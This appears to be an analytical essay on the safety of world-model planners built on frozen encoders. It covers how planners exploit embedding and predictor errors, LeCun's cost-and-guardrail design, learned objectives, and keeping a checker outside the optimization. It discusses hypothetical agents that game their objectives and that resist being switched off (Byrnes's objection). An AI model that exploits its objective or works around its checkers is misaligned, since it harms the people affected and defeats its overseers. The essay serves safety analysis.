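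By contrast, more search of the original kind did little to help. When Liu and colleagues gave H-JEPA's planner five times as many starting sequences at its lowest level, average success was 70%, compared with 72% before. Across three runs, the original planner solved 46 of the 50 tasks at least once, so the frozen world model was good enough for most goals, but the search did not reliably find the right plans.

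Li and colleagues train their proposal networks on a mixture of predicted distance and imitation. Across 30 frozen world models, this raised success rates by up to 33 percentage points and made the longer tasks 9.6 to 18.8 times faster. *AdaJEPA* aims to reduce prediction error by updating the world model as the robot acts, with as little as one training step per replanning.

None of these methods targets encoder errors. Liu and colleagues' "real" distance is itself an embedding distance, so a robot that squatted instead of kneeling would count as an improvement in their measurements. Staying close to recorded behaviour may still give some protection, since a robot is less likely to reach a strange posture if its recordings contain none. But the recordings used to train these systems often include random or exploratory movement, so a planner that keeps to familiar behaviour need not be safe.

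### Goals too far away to steer by

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, asked how distant a goal can be before the embedding distance stops helping. They trained predictors on top of five frozen encoders (V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2), all ViT-L models with roughly 300 million parameters. The tasks came from Meta-World, a simulated robot-arm benchmark.

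At points along successful demonstrations, the world model ranked the expert's next five steps against 100 random alternatives, using only the embedding distance to a later image from the same demonstration. Alrasheed and colleagues define the plannable range as the largest number of steps to that image at which the expert's actions still rank in the top 10%. The range was ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and between five and ten for the others, while the expert took 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. In recordings of real robots, the range was at most five steps.

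A predictor 81 times larger predicted more accurately but did not extend the planner's range, and neither did training the predictor on rollouts of more than five steps. Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, whose predictions are exact, and the embedding distance with the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. The planner still looked five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% of the time when it was twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps.

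So the planner would have failed more than half the time even with a perfect predictor and a perfect encoder. Distance is a poor guide because progress often begins with a detour. To pick something up, an arm may first have to move its gripper away and around to the other side, which takes it further from the goal picture. A planner that evaluates only those five steps gives the detour a bad score.

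The repairs that worked gave the planner new images, a longer planning horizon or closer goals. When it planned each move from its own predictions without observing the real outcomes, it completed 23% of tasks. Replanning from new images raised this to 30%, and planning thirty steps ahead instead of five raised it to 52%, with six times the computation. With five-step plans and an image of a subgoal five steps ahead, success was 76%. The subgoals came from an expert's successful run of the same episode, which a robot wouldn't have on a new task.

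The same world model was also useful for choosing among actions proposed by another system. A pretrained robot policy that turns images and instructions directly into actions succeeded 65% of the time alone. When it proposed eight action sequences and the world model picked the one predicted to come closest to a nearby subgoal, success rose to 77%. Alrasheed and colleagues varied the number of proposals on seven of the tasks, and success peaked at 16. The experiment doesn't show whether a much larger number would have done harm.

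#### A distance that stops rising

Singh found a worse version of the same problem in TwoRoom, a small environment in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Prediction error did not cause this drop. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

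The problem was that embedding distance was a poor guide to distance in the rooms when positions were far apart. Singh placed the agent at many positions and compared the distances between them in the rooms with the distances between their embeddings. The average embedding distance was 15.9 for positions up to 20 units apart and 20.6 for positions 80 to 100 units apart, where it stopped rising. Beyond 150 units it fell to 19.9, so an agent 110 units from its goal could improve its score slightly by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started.

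The embedding still contained the agent's position, which a linear formula could recover almost perfectly. When Singh kept both networks unchanged and replaced the distance with a score learned from recordings, success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%.

These results come from one environment and one training run per model, and the encoder was tiny and trained only on TwoRoom. A large pretrained encoder might order distances better. Over the course of Alrasheed and colleagues' demonstrations, the embedding distance to the target did fall almost steadily, but the planner still gave its candidates nearly the same scores when the target was far away. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern about moving objects in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. The object's position and orientation matter there, but an embedding distance may not reflect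 either.

### What happens when the encoder changes

A planner's encoder has to recognize the goal, and its embeddings have to be predictable and change when the robot acts. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that avoid collapse but still omit physical information needed for planning.

Strohm and colleagues built SLIM, a task in which a small disc has to push several small objects to coloured zones. LeWorldModel, which had solved 98% of Push-T trials, solved only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. The disc rarely hits an object, and random actions change only 0.37% of the picture per step, so the encoder could leave the disc and the objects out of its embeddings and still make the embeddings easy to predict. The embeddings then hardly depended on what the robot did, so the planner gave every plan almost the same score.

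Their fix was to train the encoder together with a small network that predicted, from two successive embeddings, the action taken between them. This made the encoder retain information about actions, and average success rose from 0.3% to 34.8%.

They also tried replacing their own encoder, which has 5.5 million parameters, with DINOv2-S, a frozen pretrained encoder with about 22 million. The table lists these tests with others that changed the encoder.

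| Comparison | Encoders | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Push-T, all frozen | ResNet-18, R3M, DINO (one vector per image), DINOv2 (one vector per patch) | 20%, 42%, 44%, 90% |
| Strohm and colleagues, without the extra network | small trained encoder, frozen DINOv2-S | 0.0%, 4.8% |
| Strohm and colleagues, with the extra network | small trained encoder, frozen DINOv2-S | 36.8%, 16.3% |
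| Strohm and colleagues, with the extra network, both trained | 5.5 million parameters, 22 million parameters | 34.8%, 3.3% |
| Lanji and colleagues, both trained | ViT-Small, ViT-Large | 73.9%, 75.8% |

The two figures for the small encoder with the extra network differ because the higher one is from its best training run and the lower one is the average of three runs.

In the first row, the largest gain came with the switch from one vector per image to one per patch. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to the information patch vectors keep about where things are. On the simple maze task, all four encoders succeeded at least 94% of the time, so the choice of encoder mattered only where the task needed precision.

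The frozen DINOv2-S did better than the small encoder before the small one received the extra training, and much worse than it afterwards. Part of the reason is that the extra network could adjust only a thin layer on top of the frozen encoder. This result supports training the encoder on the task, but it is not evidence about the effect of size, because the two encoders also differ in almost every other way.

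The last two rows vary size more directly. Strohm and colleagues retrained their own encoder at four times the size, and success fell sharply. The average error in stored object positions also rose from 15 pixels to 72. They trained both versions for the same number of epochs and warn that the larger one may not have finished learning, so the result probably reflects limited training more than size.

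*UniJEPA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite, a gain of 1.9 points for a much larger encoder. Its table gives no error bars. Even with 1,000 trials per encoder, the gain would be about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

Alrasheed and colleagues instead compared five frozen encoders of the same size that were trained differently. The encoders' order still changed from test to test. DINOv2 ranked actions best with five-step plans but came fourth when the alternatives were slightly altered versions of the expert's actions. In full tasks, DINOv2 did best with distant targets and V-JEPA 2.1 with near ones.

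None of these comparisons uses frozen encoders that differ only in size and share their training data and method, so they don't support larger encoders the way the kneeling experiment does. A richer embedding might even make planning worse. Singh compared two versions of LeWorldModel that spread their information over about 19 and 68 of the 192 available dimensions. The version using about 19 reached 66% of distant goals and the other reached 26%, perhaps because the extra dimensions held details unrelated to position that still counted towards the distance. The two versions also differed in other ways, and Singh doesn't claim to have found the cause.

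### What a stronger planner would do to these failures

Most of the failed agents in these tests probably ended in states that scored poorly on their own objectives. Singh's agents wandered to places with some of the worst distance scores, and the planner's score on SLIM was almost flat. These failures are the opposite of an agent reaching a wrong state that scores well.

A stronger planner usually fixes bad guidance, as happened when Alrasheed and colleagues let the planner look thirty steps ahead, but it also makes a high-scoring wrong state easier to find. Suppose the deep squat, at an embedding distance of 1, lies twenty steps from where the robot starts. A planner that looks five steps ahead may wander without coming near it. Extending the search to twenty steps fixes the guidance, and the robot goes straight to the squat.

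The lack of recorded cases of planners exploiting a large encoder is only weak evidence that large encoders are safe. Current planners search only a short way ahead, mostly on simple simulated tasks, so they would seldom have reached a state that exploits the encoder's errors even if one existed. The exploitation that has been recorded doesn't prove that fixed objectives are unsafe either, because it involved the predictor's errors and would shrink with a better predictor, whatever the encoder's size.

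At present, the predictor's errors and the planner's short horizon cause most of the trouble, and engineers are working on both. As the predictor and planner improve, the frozen encoder's errors will make up a growing share of what a planner can exploit. Experiments in which the predictor is the weakest part therefore give little information about how the agent will behave when the encoder is the weakest part.

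A success rate does not distinguish episodes that failed despite getting close to the goal in embedding space from episodes that never got close. The same limitation applies to the encoders with which the humanoid never learned to kneel. Separating the two kinds of failure would require recording how close each failed episode came.

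## World-model agents whose objective is itself learned

Singh's agents reached far more of their distant goals when a score learned from recordings replaced the embedding distance as the objective. A designer can therefore keep an encoder frozen and train the objective on top of it.

An objective trained this way gets only part of the benefit of a larger encoder. If an encoder gives two images the same embedding, any objective computed from that embedding scores them the same, however it is trained. A larger encoder that separates more images lets the objective make more distinctions, but how many it learns depends on the labels. A richer embedding also contains more irrelevant details that happen to accompany success in a small training set, such as a patch of sunlight where the robot knelt.

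### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

The best-known plan for an agent of this kind comes from Yann LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, written when he worked at Meta. A perception module turns sensor readings into a representation of the world's state, and a world model predicts the states that would follow from proposed actions. A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun likens to discomfort, and the planner searches for actions that keep it low. The cost is

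$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The IC terms are the intrinsic cost, which designers write and the agent can never change. Some of the terms LeCun suggests penalize excessive force on the robot's body, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. Others encourage standing upright or give the agent social drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. The TC terms are the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A memory stores each state with its intrinsic cost, and training minimizes the squared difference between the critic's estimate for a state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. Suppose a robot leans too far forward and hits the floor half a second later. The critic learns to give the lean a high cost, so next time the planner can reject it without simulating the fall.

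The critic's errors partly correct themselves, because a robot that follows an over-optimistic estimate then records the real intrinsic cost. Nothing corrects the intrinsic cost itself, so if it scores a deep squat as a kneel, the critic will learn to accurately predict a low intrinsic cost for squats. LeCun accepts this rigidity to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting.

The agent can't alter the term for pain, but a "configurator" module sets the weights *u* and *v* for each task, so the agent might still give that term a weight near zero. A designer would have to limit the weights as well as the terms.

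### Safety by objectives and guardrails

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that such systems would be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". The slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models*, describe this design, with a task cost on the final predicted state and "guardrail" costs on every predicted state along the way. For the humanoid, the task cost might be the distance to a kneeling pose, and a guardrail might penalize any step in which its hand strikes a bystander. In a hierarchy of world models, each level has its own guardrails.

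LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion by the time of the lecture (Brown University, 2026). The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes the company as aiming for systems that are "controllable and safe". The lecture slides repeat the phrase as a goal but include no test of it. They recommend using reinforcement learning to adjust the world model or the critic only when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

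In an interview Fortune published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run agents, according to Constantin (2026) in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. A sandbox restricts an agent whatever its objective is, so this explanation doesn't support the claim about objectives.

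One advantage of LeCun's design is that an engineer can inspect or change a guardrail without retraining the agent. Another is that an agent with a more accurate world model will foresee more violations, so a more capable agent is safer if the guardrail is right.

How well a guardrail works depends heavily on how the planner combines it with the distance to the goal. If a bystander stands where the robot should kneel, kneeling beside them might leave a distance of 8, while pushing them away reduces it to 2. A guardrail that adds a penalty of 5 for pushing brings that total to 7, so the planner still pushes. A penalty of 10 prevents this, but only for goals where pushing reduces the distance by less than 10. A hard constraint removes the trade-off, because the planner discards every plan predicted to involve a push. LeCun's slides describe a search "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests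 a constraint, but their diagrams show cost terms. Either version needs a way to recognize a push in a predicted embedding, which would probably be another learned score.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2023) objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun never shows which intrinsic cost would produce a controllable or kind agent. The cost terms LeCun suggests might do the opposite. An agent with a cost for low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging, and one with a cost for boredom has a reason to get around people who offer nothing new. Byrnes argues that dropping hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't solve this, because curiosity may be essential and almost any goal gives an agent some reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

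The social terms are meant to counteract this, so Byrnes considers how someone might build one. People might watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 for things such as whether somebody nearby is joyful or in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designer would freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. An agent could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they praised it.

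Byrnes's frozen network resembles an embedding-based objective, and he expects it to fail in a similar way. The network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the agent has tried. In both cases, the agent's search steers it toward the errors. Byrnes's example is an agent that edits films of happy people and finds that certain textures raise the score. LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the perception module's output, rather than raw pixels, as its input, so some of these tricks might disappear in the encoding. But this protection is limited, because the fooling images that Freiberger and colleagues made for CLIP worked through the encoder.

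The objection is stronger against the social terms than against the physical ones. A force limit on the knees doesn't need a learned model to evaluate it, and a robot that only has to kneel doesn't need empathy. Byrnes is concerned with agents that can do human-level research. Such agents need broad goals and can reach states nobody has rated.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a forum post written in reply, proposes changes to the architecture. It concedes that the design is not provably safe but points out that the other practical approaches aren't either. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing cost function. LeCun does not seem to have answered Byrnes directly, and another forum poster complained in *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable* that LeCun had not responded to any criticism of the plan. LeCun has argued elsewhere that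 intelligence doesn't by itself bring a drive to dominate. Byrnes can accept that, because he argues that the agent seeks control as a means to whatever its cost function rewards.

### Learning a distance that follows the path

Recent learned costs are much more modest than LeCun's. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested two tasks in which a ball must pass through a doorway to reach a goal in another room or navigate a U-shaped maze. The distance between frozen I-JEPA embeddings was a useful guide near the goal but often favoured places just across the wall from it.

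The encoder and world model stay frozen while a small network, an adapter, learns to change the embeddings only when the planner computes the distance to the goal. At the start, the adapter changes nothing. The planner makes attempts from positions close to a goal, where the raw distance works, and the program records the images from the ball's viewpoint. In a successful attempt, later images should be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so training penalizes the adapter whenever its distance doesn't place a later image closer by at least a set margin. The planner then starts from further away, using the improved distance, and the cycle repeats.

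The only outside label was whether each attempt had reached its goal. Mylonas and Spyropoulos knew the length of the shortest legal path from every position but used it only for evaluation. They ranked images from failed attempts by their adapted distance to the routes of successful attempts. They tested planning on ten goals per environment that they had not used to train the adapter.

| Test | Raw distance | Adapted distance |
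|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, success in 50 trials | 54% | 98% |
| Goal in the other room, success in 25 of those trials | 24% | 96% |
| U-shaped maze, success in 50 trials | 82% | 96% |
| Wall and doorway moved, pairs of positions in the right order | 71.9% | 85.8% |
| Wall and doorway moved, positions across the wall from the goal | 48.5% | 77.1% |

These are large gains from a weak label, and in the two-room task the adapter kept all 27 of the raw distance's successes and added 22. The tests with a moved wall are weaker evidence, because they compared the distance with the legal path and didn't check whether the planner succeeded. A separate adapter was trained for each environment, so the results don't show that one adapter would work in both.

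Training the adapter on the order of states in time could even stop the robot from settling for a deep squat. A robot that kneels may pass through a squat on the way, and the adapter would then learn to score the squat worse than the kneel. This works only if something confirms that the robot ended up kneeling. If a squat passes that check, training will lower the squat's distance to the goal.

### Training embeddings on the robot's own body

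Unlike the adapter, which leaves the encoder unchanged, the method Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* changes the embeddings. They trained a LeWorldModel encoder and predictor together with two small extra networks. One predicted the robot's joint angles, gripper state and hand position from a single embedding, and the other predicted from two embeddings how far each joint had moved between them. The labels came from the robot's own sensors, so nobody had to annotate the data, and both extra networks could be discarded after training.

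Without this training, the correlation between the hand's real rotation and an estimate read from the embedding was at most 0.11. The correlation was about 0.5 for frozen DINOv2, which was pretrained on far more images, and 0.98 for the new encoder. So pretraining on a large image collection had only partly captured a quantity that the robot's own sensors already measure.

Yan and colleagues tested planning with a network that takes the embeddings of the current image and the goal and outputs an action, without searching over distances. After five passes over the training data, it reached 95.0% of simulated block-moving goals with the new embeddings and 80.7% with the ordinary LeWorldModel's. After ten passes, it reached 80.5% with frozen DINOv2. Nearly all the gain came from the joint-movement label, since removing it lowered success to 81.3%. On a real two-armed robot, policies trained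 from demonstrations succeeded in 79.3% of trials with the new embeddings, compared with 60.0% for the ordinary LeWorldModel.

Yan and colleagues tested all the models on the same 200 simulated goals but don't describe those goals as unseen, so the result is weaker evidence about new goals than the adapter's result. The labels also cover only the robot's body. They would help the embedding separate a squat from a kneel, because the joint angles differ, but would not help it represent a fallen chair or an injured bystander.

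The two studies show that a little task experience can greatly improve an objective. Neither trained the same objective on a small and a large version of one encoder, so they don't show how much a larger encoder would improve it.

### When one upgrade strengthens both sides

Installing each new encoder as it appears and refitting the objective on top may not make an agent safer. The world model and the objective use the same encoder, so a better one improves both the agent's planning and its objective. Whether the agent becomes safer depends on which improves faster. A new encoder also changes the meaning of any objective trained on the old one.

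In DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2, the world model and the objective share an encoder, and LeCun's perception module likewise feeds both his world model and his cost. Mylonas and Spyropoulos use an adapter to improve the objective while the world model still gets the original embeddings. Changing the world model's encoder without affecting the objective is harder, because a new encoder also changes the input to the objective.

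It is less certain that a better encoder strengthens both sides. The best support comes from Yan and colleagues, whose extra training made the robot's state easier to read and cut the predictor's error over 150 simulator steps by 67%. The comparison is rough because they measured each model's error in its own embedding space, and they changed the labels rather than the encoder's size. Evidence on size is less encouraging. Mylonas and Spyropoulos compared raw distances from a large I-JEPA encoder and a much smaller DINOv2, using rendered images so that the predictor played no part. Neither encoder reliably ordered positions by how far the ball had to travel, and the better encoder varied with the goal.

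Suppose a larger encoder improves both the objective and the planner's predictions. Suppose also that some states outscore every goal state, and that the planner picks one if it considers any of them. The larger encoder makes these states ten times rarer, but more accurate predictions let the planner consider more candidates, which raises its chance of finding one.

| Encoder | Share of wrong states | Candidates considered | Chance of picking a wrong state |
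|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| New | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| New | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| New | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 63.2% |

If the encoder and the agent's search both improve tenfold, the failure rate stays the same. An engineer who installs the new encoder, sees failures fall to 1%, and then makes the search a hundred times longer ends up with a much higher failure rate than before the upgrade.

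The optimists have a good argument that a better encoder could eliminate the errors entirely. If it scores every wrong state the robot can reach below a correct one, the planner will never pick a wrong state, however long it searches. That seems achievable for a kneeling robot in an empty room. It's much less plausible for an agent that can build things or rearrange its surroundings, because those abilities let it reach more states. A better encoder should also help the planner recognize guardrail violations, but it won't fix a wrongly specified guardrail. No study seems to have measured both rates of improvement for a series of encoders, so whether the optimists are right is a guess.

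Replacing the encoder can change what a learned cost measures, and this part of the argument hardly needs an experiment. Suppose an old encoder outputs two numbers, the height of the robot's knees and the brightness of the floor, and a learned cost consists of the first number. If a new encoder outputs the same two numbers in the opposite order, the cost now measures brightness, and the planner will choose actions that lead to a dark floor. This happens because the weights of a learned cost refer to particular positions in the vector. The swap doesn't affect the raw distance to a goal image, because the program encodes the goal again with the new encoder.

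If perception keeps learning, LeCun's intrinsic cost can come to reward something else even though its code never changes, because it takes its input from the perception module. His critic, as *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes it, also depends on perception. Costs computed directly from a force sensor or a battery gauge would avoid this dependence. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* mentions damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints as examples of intrinsic cost, and some of those could be computed from such sensors.

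Even a guardrail that does not use the embedding can stop working when the encoder changes. In the example with the bystander, a penalty of 10 for pushing was enough to prevent it when pushing reduced the distance from 8 to 2. If a new encoder triples all distances, pushing reduces the distance from 24 to 6, which outweighs the penalty, and the planner pushes again.

The obvious remedy is to refit the cost function on the new embeddings, which may take little work. A designer who has saved the images can encode them again and reuse the comparisons from successful attempts without running the robot. Comparisons from failed attempts are less reusable, because Mylonas and Spyropoulos ranked those images with the adapter they had at the time. A planner with the new encoder may also go to places that the saved images don't show.

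### Freezing the objective

A designer can avoid the change of meaning by freezing the learned objective together with its encoder. Earlier tests remain informative, and engineers can spend years looking for the errors of one score. But the old objective wouldn't work on a new predictor's embeddings, so the designer would have to train either another predictor for the old encoder or a network that translates new embeddings into old ones. Either would add errors for the planner to exploit. The objective would also stay as inaccurate as before while the planner improved, so the tests would cover a shrinking share of the states the agent could reach. Limiting the planner's search would keep the agent within tested states but would give up the extra ability that the upgrade was meant to provide.

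### Retraining on the states the agent reaches

Retraining puts new labels where the planner actually goes. In Gao and colleagues' formula, each retraining of the proxy lets the policy move further before the true score falls. The adapter's training applies this to a world model, with three rounds of attempts and fitting for each of the eight distances from the goal in the two-room task.

Labeling is the main burden. The two-room adapter needed 6,121 attempts, which the simulator judged automatically. A person spending half a minute on each would need about 51 hours, and this task has only one layout and a ball with two coordinates. Mylonas and Spyropoulos warn that covering the starting positions gets rapidly harder as coordinates are added.

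Retraining also corrects an error only after the agent has reached it. This does little harm in a simulator, but in a kitchen the first fall may break the robot or hurt someone. The agent will also learn the judge's mistakes. Most attempts in the two-room task succeeded (5,721), so the training data contained relatively few failures, the kind of data that improved robot evaluators most. A stronger planner would need more frequent retraining, because it can move further from the labelled states between updates.

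### Keeping a checker outside the optimization

A checker evaluates what the agent does or plans to do but contributes nothing to the score the planner minimizes. The planner therefore has no direct way to search for the checker's errors. A slow, compute-heavy checker is also practical, because it evaluates only the chosen plan rather than thousands of candidates.

This separation is easy to lose by accident. Suppose a checker misses 1% of bad plans, with independent errors, and the planner keeps proposing bad ones. If each veto only makes the planner try its next-best plan, the chance that a bad plan gets through within 100 tries is 63%. If the first veto instead stops the robot and calls a person, the chance is 1%, but every veto then interrupts the robot's work, including false alarms. Developers who retrain an agent until the checker stops rejecting its plans are also optimizing against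 the checker, only more slowly.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with a critic that predicts safety costs and is only partly separate from the agent's policy. Training the policy never changes the critic's weights. But the critic takes the agent's own internal representation as input, and the policy is penalized during training for high predicted cost, so it still learns to find actions that the critic rates as safe. This probably makes the agent safer on average, but the critic can't serve as an independent check on its safety.

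An independent checker for an agent that plans by embedding distance would need a different source of information, because a second encoder looking at the same picture may share the first one's errors. For the kneeling robot, designers could apply a simple rule directly to the sensors' joint-angle readings, which Yan and colleagues used as training labels. The rule would catch a deep squat even if the encoder scored it highly. Somebody would have to write the rule and maintain the sensors, and designers turned to embeddings to avoid specifying joint angles. But a checker's rule can be cruder than a reward because the robot doesn't learn from it.
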